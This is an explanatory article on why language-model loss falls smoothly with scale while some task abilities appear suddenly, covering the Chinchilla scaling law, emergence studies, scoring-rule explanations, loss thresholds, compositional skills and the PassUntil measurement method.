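# How smooth loss scaling and sudden abilities can both be true of neural networks

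## Two observations: loss falls smoothly, some abilities appear suddenly

Research on neural scaling studies how a neural network's performance changes with more parameters, data or computing power. It has produced two findings that are hard to reconcile, even though they concern the same language models, trained in the same way. The models' average prediction error falls along a smooth curve as they grow, regular enough that researchers can estimate a large model's error from a set of small ones. But scores on certain tasks did not improve smoothly in the models of 2020 to 2022. On three-digit arithmetic, for example, scores stayed close to zero through several tenfold increases in computing power and then rose steeply.

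A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually comes next in real text gets a higher probability.

The error at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. The average error over a large body of text is the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss. Some researchers prefer its exponential, the perplexity. A loss of 2.08 is a perplexity of 8, which is the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

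"Scale" can mean the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, or the training compute C, counted in elementary arithmetic operations (FLOPs). The three are related by C ≈ 6ND. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network computes its prediction, and in four more operations when the network computes how to adjust its parameters. It matters which of the three a graph shows, because they need not grow together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter for the lowest loss on a fixed training budget, and notes that developers deliberately use far more when they want a small model that takes little compute to run.

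### The Chinchilla formula and the excess loss

The best-known description of the smooth curve comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this scaling law to their final losses:

$$L(N,D) = A + \frac{B}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{C}{D^{0.28}}, \qquad A = 1.69,\quad B = 406.4,\quad C = 410.7$$

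Here C is a constant, not the compute. The formula is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the team then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its conclusions. Chinchilla clearly outperformed the company's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same amount of compute.

The constant A is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many sentences can continue in several ways. The B term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the C term is the loss added by training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. Together, the B and C terms make up the excess loss, the only part that a better model can remove.

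Most of the total is the part that cannot be removed, which makes progress look smaller than it is. Take a model of 70 billion parameters and raise its training data from 100 billion tokens to a trillion. The total loss drops from 2.12 to 1.95, less than 8 percent. The data term drops from 0.34 to 0.18, almost by half, since 10 to the power 0.28 is about 1.9. If parameters and data both grow tenfold, the whole excess halves:

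| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Excess loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 100 billion | 0.183 | 0.342 | 0.524 | 2.214 |
| 70 billion | 1 trillion | 0.083 | 0.179 | 0.263 | 1.953 |
| 700 billion | 10 trillion | 0.038 | 0.094 | 0.132 | 1.822 |

The second and third rows extrapolate beyond the models in the fit.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use this arithmetic to explain why a tiny change in loss can go with a big change in behaviour. Their example is a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader knows at once who "they" are, so there is no unavoidable uncertainty about the answer. A model that gives councilmen and demonstrators equal probability has a loss of 0.69 on that question, all of it excess. Mistakes of understanding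 therefore add to the excess loss, which is the small part of the total that halves in this arithmetic.

The size of that part is less certain than the formula makes it look. Arora and Goyal point out that the unavoidable loss can't be measured directly from a corpus. It has to be estimated from a fit, and it also depends on how the text is split into tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and estimated an unavoidable loss of 1.82, constants of 482 and 2,085, and exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. They traced the differences from the original fit to an optimiser that had stopped too early and to rounding in the printed exponents. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the original constants give an excess of about 0.25 and the refitted ones about 0.16. The two fits disagree substantially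 about the size of the excess, but its rate of decline is much more certain, since under the refit a tenfold increase in both parameters and data still cuts the excess by slightly more than half.

### Abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the second finding its standard statement in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph of score against scale, the score for such an ability stays near chance up to some threshold and is well above chance beyond it.

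"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes results from a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOPs of training compute. Scores for Google's LaMDA rose sharply only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOPs. The paper also covers MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25 percent. Versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla with around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing. Versions with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better, and Chinchilla reached 67.5 percent.

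The Word in Context test, which measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how such a threshold could mislead experts. Given a single worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that redesign.

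These thresholds apply to particular models from 2020 to 2022 and are not fixed properties of the tasks. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while two larger models, LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion, did not. They suspect that better training data and differences in architecture explain this. So few models also make it hard to judge how sharp the rise is. Gopher's MMLU score rises sharply between the versions with 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, but the larger used about forty times the compute, and a gradual rise between them would have produced the same two points on the graph.

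Many of the cases come from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 of these tasks by looking at the curves. They classed 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly, and 45 as tasks on which no model beat chance; the other 40 fit none of these groups. A task's subject was a poor predictor of its group. For example, several simple arithmetic tasks improved smoothly, but a modified arithmetic task was emergent.

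The creators of BIG-bench wanted something less dependent on the eye and defined two numbers, linearity and breakthroughness. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formulas. Put the models in order of size and call their scores y₁, y₂ and so on. Let I be the gap between the best and the worst score, with a minus sign if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst. Then

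$$\text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean of } (y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad \text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median of } (y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

Linearity and breakthroughness differ only in that linearity uses a mean and breakthroughness uses a median. Suppose six models score 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. Every step is 10 points, and both measures equal 5. Now suppose the scores are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 percent. The one large step raises the mean, so linearity falls to about 2.4. The median step is only 1 point, so breakthroughness rises to 50.

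The construction has two weaknesses. If most steps are zero, the median is also zero and breakthroughness has no finite value. The formulas also use only the order of the model sizes, so a doubling of compute and a fortyfold increase both count as one step. A task that improves steadily can therefore score high on breakthroughness if the family of models has a wide gap in the middle of its size range.

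### Different things that look like a jump

An ability can appear suddenly across model sizes, when separate networks are compared after training, or during training, as a single network processes more data. Either kind of jump can occur without the other.

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) examined copies of Meta's OPT models saved at intervals during training, at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They identified 6 breakthrough tasks among 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. On these 6, the finished models improved suddenly from one size to the next, but accuracy grew gradually during training. Averaged over all 74 tasks, accuracy closely tracked perplexity, whatever the model's size. This suggests that the finished models were a few widely spaced points on a curve that the saved copies filled in. However,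 the evidence covers only one family of models and one task format, and the curves for individual tasks fluctuated a good deal.

Real jumps also occur within training. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads form abruptly, and that the model's ability to use examples from its prompt develops at the same time. Induction heads are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Xia and colleagues cite this work but found no such abrupt change in anything they measured themselves.

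A curve can also look steep because of its horizontal axis. Graphs of scale usually have a logarithmic axis, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same width. For example, a score exactly proportional to compute might be 0.1 percent at 10²¹ FLOPs, 1 percent at 10²² and 10 percent at 10²³. These scores form a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic one the curve stays near zero and then rises steeply. For this reason, Arora and Goyal consider "slow emergence" a better name for most of what the literature reports.

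Redrawing the graph with a linear compute axis does not fully settle whether an ability appears suddenly. Seven of the eight GPT-3 models in Wei and colleagues' data used under 8 percent of the compute of the largest, so they crowd together at the left edge, with no data between them and the largest model. Developers also plan in multiples of their last budget, so an ability that arrives within one tenfold increase can catch them unprepared whether or not the underlying curve is straight.

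Grokking is different from the sudden appearance of abilities in larger models. The term comes from a 2022 paper by Power and colleagues on small algorithmic datasets, and it means late generalisation: a network fits its training examples, fails for a long time on new examples of the same kind, and then learns to solve those too after further training on the same data. Grokking therefore requires a gap between performance on training data and performance on new data. Large language models are mostly trained on each piece of text only once or a few times, and Arora and Goyal note that their loss on held-out text ends up almost equal to their training loss. An ability that first appears at 70 billion parameters is therefore usually not the result of a model perfectly memorising its training set and generalising later.

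### What a reconciliation has to explain

The smooth total is the easier half of the problem, because an average can hide sudden events. Suppose an ability matters at one token in 100,000, and acquiring it raises the model's probability for the correct token there from 50% to 100%. The average loss then falls by only 0.000007, too little to see on a plotted curve. Xia and colleagues saw a milder version of this in OPT, where overall perplexity declined steadily while the perplexity of some tokens had already levelled off, that of others was still falling, and that of a third group was rising. But this does not explain why the average follows a power law, which requires the hidden events to arrive at a particular rate as scale grows.

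It also does not explain why a part should change suddenly at all. The steepness might come from the scoring rule, the structure of the task, or the way networks learn. Explaining a given ability may require more than one of these.

The hardest thing to explain is the scale at which an ability appears. The Chinchilla formula gives a loss for any N and D, but it contains no term for arithmetic or any other ability, and the same ability appeared at 13 billion parameters in one family of models and at 68 billion in another. A theory can explain both the smooth fall in loss and the sudden appearance of abilities without predicting that scale, which is what anyone worried about a dangerous ability arriving without warning most needs to know.

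## How scoring rules can turn gradual improvement into a jump

The simplest explanation of a sudden ability is that it grew gradually and the scoring rule hid the early growth. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed this explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a reply to Wei and colleagues. The paper questions both the sharpness of the reported jumps and the claim that nobody could have predicted them from smaller models.

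### From a smooth loss to a steep score

Take a task with one correct answer that is L tokens long, such as the digits of a sum. Suppose the model's loss on these tokens falls as a power of its number of parameters N, with positive constants c and a:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The formula has no term for unavoidable loss, because a perfect model would give the only right answer a probability of one. Taking the exponential of the negative loss gives the probability of the correct token:

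$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

Exact-match scoring gives 1 point if all L tokens are right and nothing otherwise. If every token independently has the same chance p of being right, the average score is

$$\text{exact match} \approx p(N)^{L} = e^{-L\,(c/N)^{a}}$$

A researcher could instead count the wrong tokens in the same answers, which gives about L(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, the two scores behave very differently:

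| Chance that a token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens out of 10 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five expected mistakes but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 removes half as many mistakes but adds 49 points. Someone who sees only the exact-match column would conclude that the model learned the task in the second step.

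Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that the independence assumption is false and use it as an approximation. The error can be large. Suppose a model gets every token right on half of the questions and 60 percent of tokens right on the rest. Its average token accuracy is 80 percent, but its exact-match score is about 50 percent, compared with the 11 percent in the table. Average token accuracy is therefore not enough to predict the score.

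On a logarithmic axis of model size, a longer answer shifts the curve to the right, by a factor of L to the power 1/a, without making it steeper. The steepness depends only on a, the rate at which the loss on the answer tokens falls. The ReFORM Reading Group (2026), in slides that share the paper's title, illustrates a near-vertical rise with a = 10, at which a model would go from 1 to 50 percent exact match with about 20 percent more parameters. With a = 1, the same rise takes 6.6 times as many parameters. With a = 0.34, the Chinchilla exponent for the average loss on text, it takes about 260 times as many.

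So the scoring rule produces a steep jump only if the loss on the answer tokens falls much faster than the average loss. This is quite possible for arithmetic, and the argument requires only a smooth decline, not an exact power law. But the argument doesn't explain why the model improves so quickly on those tokens.

### What a small test set hides

A typical test has too few questions to reliably distinguish an exact-match score of 0.001 from zero. In the first row of the table, the model answers about one question in 1,024 correctly. It has a 91 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, and still a 38 percent chance on a test of 1,000. A researcher would need around 10,000 questions to count on seeing a handful of correct answers.

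Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo call the smallest possible score above zero the resolution of the test, which is one divided by the number of questions. If a test has too few questions, a slow rise in accuracy from 0.00001 to 0.001 looks like a flat line at zero. This affects exact match more than a count of wrong tokens, because exact-match accuracy shrinks so fast as answers get longer. Researchers can measure such small accuracies by writing more questions or by sampling many answers to each one. Wide gaps between model sizes, like the one in the Gopher family, also make improvement look more sudden.

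### Three tests of the explanation

In their first test, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo collected answers from the four versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two two-digit numbers or added two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the correct answer. Under this metric, performance improved smoothly with size.

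They also generated more test questions and kept exact match as the metric. All four models, even the smallest, now scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the derivation predicts. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because it removes the flat line at zero without changing the scoring rule. However, they tested only four models, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. The 13-billion-parameter version, where Wei and colleagues saw arithmetic scores rise, lies in that gap.

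The second test was a survey of BIG-bench. Using the benchmark's breakthroughness score, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found possible emergent abilities under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, the abilities appeared under 4 metrics, and two of these accounted for over 92 percent of the cases: exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the model's most probable option is correct. The researchers argue that if models really acquire abilities suddenly, the jumps should appear under every reasonable metric.

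The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results uses those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The paper's warning about chance findings is more convincing. The paper estimates about a million combinations of task, metric and model family. Its round numbers (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to only 88,000, but even among that many curves, some will look like jumps by chance.

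After the survey, they checked LaMDA directly, because its outputs were available through BIG-bench. LaMDA's scores on some tasks jumped under multiple-choice grade, but the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others).

In the third test, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tried to create sudden abilities in vision models, where researchers had not reported any, by changing the scoring rule. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on CIFAR-100 photographs. The average rebuilding error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the team counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, larger networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed similar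 jumps when they got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly. These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but not that one did so in any particular language model.

Schaeffer and his colleagues write in the paper that they do not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer was less careful in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, where he said, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The evidence supports the paper's more cautious claim.

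### Why multiple choice is harder to predict

Multiplying probabilities over a long answer can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer may be a single letter. These tests have a threshold of a different kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, expresses the score of a model of scale s as the probability that a continuous quantity Z exceeds a cutoff τ:

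$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$$

For multiple choice, Z can be the correct option's lead over the strongest wrong option, with a cutoff of zero. A single question then flips from wrong to right at the scale where Z passes zero. The average score on a test jumps only if many questions flip at around the same scale, and otherwise it rises gradually.

The lead depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters. They took five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question they calculated how closely a model's score tracked its training compute, repeating the calculation at every stage between the raw probability and the final mark. On ARC Challenge, a set of science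 questions, the correlations weakened like this:

| Stage | Calculation | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | Read from the model, over its whole vocabulary | About 90% |
| Probability of the correct answer | Take the exponential | The same, for rank correlations |
| Share among the options | Divide by the total probability of all options | About 40% |
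| Brier score | Add up squared errors over the options | Little or no change |
| Accuracy | 1 if the correct option has the highest share, otherwise 0 | Lower again |

Taking the exponential doesn't change the rank correlation because it keeps the models in the same order. The big drop in correlation comes at the third stage, where the wrong options first enter the calculation. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern. The full ordering of the five stages held in at least 82 to 90 percent of the comparisons, depending on the type of correlation.

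Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. Its top choice is right if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets the remaining 0.6. The Brier score also differs, at 0.48 and 0.72 respectively, although the correct answer has the same probability in both cases. So even an accurate forecast of that probability wouldn't show which case applies.

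Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that such differences don't average out over a large test, because the mark is a nonlinear function of the probabilities. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the mark only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. They also found that wrong options tend to gain probability along with the correct one as compute grows, but with a spread of several orders of magnitude. Predicting accuracy might therefore require a separate trend for every option of every question, and they leave open whether anyone can fit such trends well enough to extrapolate them.

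Although the Brier score is continuous, it was much harder to predict from compute on these benchmarks than the log-probability was. This weakens the 2023 paper's recommendation of continuous metrics as the better basis for forecasts.

### Does a smooth metric measure the ability?

A continuous metric can also be smooth because it rewards something other than the ability being tested. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) make this objection to token edit distance in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. If the correct sum is 21, the answers 22 and 11 get the same score because each has one wrong digit, even though 22 is off by one and 11 is off by ten. They argue that a metric that doesn't account for the structure of a task is unlikely to measure progress towards learning it.

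This is a fair objection to using edit distance for arithmetic. A model could improve its score by learning how many digits a sum usually has, or by getting the last digit right without carrying. The smooth curve for GPT-3 therefore doesn't prove that the models were learning addition smoothly. But the objection isn't evidence that they learned it suddenly, and it doesn't apply to the larger test set, on which small models got some whole sums right.

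Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, make a similar complaint about the Brier score. Consider a test with four options, where each letter is correct equally often. A model that ignores the question and always puts all its probability on option A gets a Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that also ignores the question but gives each option a probability of 0.25 gets 0.75. An improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows only that a model has stopped being confident without reason, and progress on the task starts below 0.75.

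Du and colleagues applied this reasoning to the LaMDA result. They assumed that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had divided the Brier score by the number of options, since the plotted values would otherwise be implausibly low. Guessing, with equal probability on every option, would then score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. Only the largest LaMDA model beat these values. If the assumption is right, the smooth curves showed the smaller models approaching the guessing score, and the ability still appeared only at the largest size.

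### Thresholds in the loss

Du and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether jumps persist when the metric changes. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested saved copies about every 43 billion tokens on twelve benchmarks. They plotted the scores against training loss instead of size or compute. Copies with the same loss got nearly the same scores, whatever their size. Scores from another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, fell mostly on the same curves. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), later work found that loss corresponds to capability even across architectures and tokenizers, as long as the training data stay fixed.

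On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For MMLU and C-Eval, the team found the same turning point when they measured the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, though for the Brier score they counted only values below 0.75 as progress.

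A threshold in the loss is compatible with a smooth scaling law. If the amount of data is fixed and the loss follows a power law in N with an unavoidable part L∞, it crosses a threshold η at a definite model size:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N^{*} = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/a}$$

Models smaller than N* score no better than guessing and larger ones do better, although nothing unusual happens to the loss at that size. However, Du and colleagues found the loss threshold η by looking at models that had already crossed it. Its value also depends on the training text and tokenizer, so another developer can't assume that improvement will begin at a loss of 2.2.

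The result is evidence against the scoring explanation on only two of the four benchmarks, because the team applied continuous metrics only to those. GSM8K requires a complete correct answer after several steps of reasoning, so its threshold could still come from the scoring rule. The curves also bend at a loss of 2.2 and then climb gradually, which is better evidence for an improvement that begins without any sign in smaller models than for a sudden jump.

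Question format is another possible cause. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, distinguishes two ways to pose a multiple-choice question. The model can see all the options and answer with a letter, or the tester can insert each answer into the text and compare the probabilities the model assigns them. Models can perform much better in the second format. A model that gives the right answer the highest probability there, but can't connect it to a letter, would score at chance in the first format, even under a continuous metric. But Du and colleagues found that RACE, a reading test with a prompt format similar to MMLU's, improved from the beginning, which suggests that format isn't the whole explanation. They suspect that MMLU is simply harder.

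### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, came close to testing the exact-match formula directly. Across 130 training runs at Apple, with up to 17 billion parameters, they modelled accuracy Q as a function of compute C by

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where A and α are constants for each benchmark and Q = 0 stands for guessing. Solving for Q gives the same curve as the exact-match formula, with compute in place of parameters. They fitted it to the smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over twelve benchmarks the average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

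These forecasts are good, but they leave out the start of the rise, which is the part at issue. When fitting the formula, the team excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. They therefore showed only that one can predict the rest of a rise once it is visible. The formula also fitted multiple-choice tests, where the derivation from long answers doesn't hold, so the good fit is weak evidence that the mechanism is correct.

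Results from other groups' models are less orderly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores relate to training loss. After the scores were transformed, they closely fit a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely. Forecasting is easier for a single laboratory with a fixed training recipe, like the Apple team.

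In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption of a constant error rate and independent errors. By the same product of probabilities, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps before its chance of a perfect record drops to one half. That is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent. To see whether real models behave this way, they gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in.

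Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual steps fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the model made more mistakes later. Larger models had this weakness too, while models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it. For models that answer directly, using first-step accuracy as p in the simple power formula would therefore have greatly overestimated success on long tasks.

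Other recent work looks for jumps that no scoring threshold could have produced. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks continuous statistics of a model's output during training, such as word length and the range of words used, and reports that several change abruptly at the same moment. These changes occurred in small models during training, so we can infer little from them about differences between finished models of different sizes. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter protocol: rescore a benchmark with a continuous metric, fit the curve below the threshold, and predict the scale at which the original score will jump. A discontinuity in the continuous metric would then count against the scoring explanation. The bend that Du and colleagues found on two exams is weaker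 evidence against that explanation because it is not a discontinuity.

### Which jumps the scoring rule accounts for

The case that scoring rules create the jump is strongest for tasks with long answers and no partial credit, such as multi-digit arithmetic, when small models have low but measurable success rates. Multiple-choice grading can also make a rise sharper, but a smoother metric doesn't make the result easy to forecast there. The surveys *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) both conclude that changing the metric removes some reported jumps but not others.

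The scoring rule doesn't explain why exam performance starts to improve at a particular loss, at least on the two exams that Du and colleagues rescored. It also can't explain cases where the probability of the correct token jumps during training, or where runs of the same size split into two clusters under a continuous metric. When the scoring rule does explain a jump, the scale of the jump depends on how quickly the model improves on the tokens that matter, which can't be determined from the overall loss.

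Even a jump that comes entirely from the scoring rule can matter in practice. The ReFORM Reading Group doubts that many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of the probability of each token. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so for a user who needs the whole program, its usefulness follows the exact-match score. If a dangerous task works only when every step succeeds, a continuous metric could give earlier warning, but the danger would still rise as steeply as the exact-match score.

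## Tasks that need several skills at once

Some tasks are all-or-nothing regardless of how a tester scores them. To book a flight for a meeting abroad, an agent has to read a calendar, search for flights, convert time zones and fill in a form. If it gets any of these wrong, the traveller misses the meeting.

Suppose a task needs m skills and a model exercises skill i correctly with probability rᵢ. If the failures are independent, the chance of success is the product

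$$P = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_m$$

The exact-match formula for long answers has the same form, with tokens in place of skills. But skills can differ greatly in difficulty, so a model may acquire them at very different scales.

### Four skills that arrive one after another

Let each skill follow an S-shaped curve in the number of parameters N:

$$r_i(N) = \frac{1}{1 + (N_i/N)^2}$$

The skill is 1 percent reliable at a tenth of the size Nᵢ, 50 percent at Nᵢ and 99 percent at ten times Nᵢ. Centre the four skills at 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters:

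| Parameters | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.000 |
| 1 billion | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.000 |
| 10 billion | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.005 |
| 100 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.495 |
| 1 trillion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.990 |

Suppose a task needs four skills, and a network learns them one after another. Its average success rate across the skills rises steadily, but its success rate on the whole task, which is the product of the four rates, stays near zero until it learns the last one. A test that scores only the whole task therefore doesn't show that the network has learned the first three.

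Multiplying the skills' success rates hides early progress here, but makes the rise only slightly steeper. Going from 1 to 50 percent success on the whole task takes about eight times as many parameters, compared with ten times for the last skill alone. If all four skills had the same centre, it would take only 3.4 times as many. A very steep jump therefore requires skills that improve together, or a last skill that improves steeply for some other reason.

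The S-shape has some experimental support. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on several sparse parity tasks, in which the network must report whether a few hidden bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Each skill grew along an S-shaped curve as training time, data or network size increased. But each input required only one skill, so the experiment supports the S-shaped curves but doesn't test the multiplication.

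### A model that learns to combine shape, colour and size

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied composition in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each of their 5,000 training images showed one object with three properties: shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). A three-digit code specified what the model should draw.

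The training set contained four of the eight possible combinations, which were large red circles and three classes that each differed from them in one property. The researchers defined the distance of a new combination as the number of properties in which it differs from the nearest training class. Three of the new combinations were at distance 1, and the fourth, the small blue triangle, was at distance 2.

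The model learned the combinations in order of distance. By the fourth pass through the data it drew rough shapes and sizes, but until about the tenth its output was strongly biased towards red, the more common colour. Around the 20th pass it could draw blue objects at distance 1, and around the 40th it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles. The order was the same when the team added background colour as a fourth property.

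Three simple classifiers judged the shape, colour and size of each generated image. For the small blue triangle, an additive score over the three properties improved smoothly, while a multiplicative one jumped. Colour kept the multiplicative score low until late in training, much as the fourth skill does in the table above.

This experiment doesn't show how well the product formula fits, because the researchers defined their score as a product. They don't report comparing the model's success on a combination with a prediction from separately measured skills. The order of learning gives some reason to doubt such a prediction. The model could draw some new combinations in blue around the 20th pass, but it needed about 20 more passes to draw a small triangle in blue. The formula assigns one reliability to each skill, but the model's reliability at "blue" depended on what else it had to draw.

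Okawa and colleagues also offer a simple model of the timing. At every step, a network learns each missing skill with probability p, independently of the others, and never forgets it. The chance that it has all n skills after t steps is

$$P(n) = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With p = 0.01, this chance reaches 50 percent after 69 steps for one skill, 183 for four and 315 for sixteen. The delay grows only logarithmically with the number of skills, so a network that has learned most of the single skills should soon be capable of many combinations of them.

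The results were less consistent outside this setting. With photographs of faces, one combination at distance 1 appeared before some of the training classes. When the researchers chose training classes that were further apart, the model drew small triangles instead of small circles, and fine-tuning didn't fix this. All the curves show one network during training. The researchers hypothesized that the same thing happens across model sizes, but they didn't test this.

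### PassUntil and success rates below the usual threshold

If a task multiplies several reliabilities, small models should succeed very rarely but not never. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, developed a way to measure such rates. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them pass, with r as low as 1 or 2, and counts the number of attempts K. The estimated success rate is

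$$PU = \frac{r}{K}$$

PassUntil samples answers until r of them pass, stopping after at most 100,000 attempts. Unlike edit distance or the Brier score, it keeps the original definition of success. But it doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing often passes. Its estimates are also noisy and tend to be too high when r is small. With r = 1 and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the estimate averages about 7 in 1,000.

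Hu and colleagues compared their measurements with the exact-match curve for long answers, writing its constants as c and α:

$$PU(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(N) = \log(-\log PU) = \log c - \alpha \log N$$

Taking the logarithm twice turns the curve into a straight line with slope −α, so α measures how fast the ability grows. The researchers call this the task scaling law.

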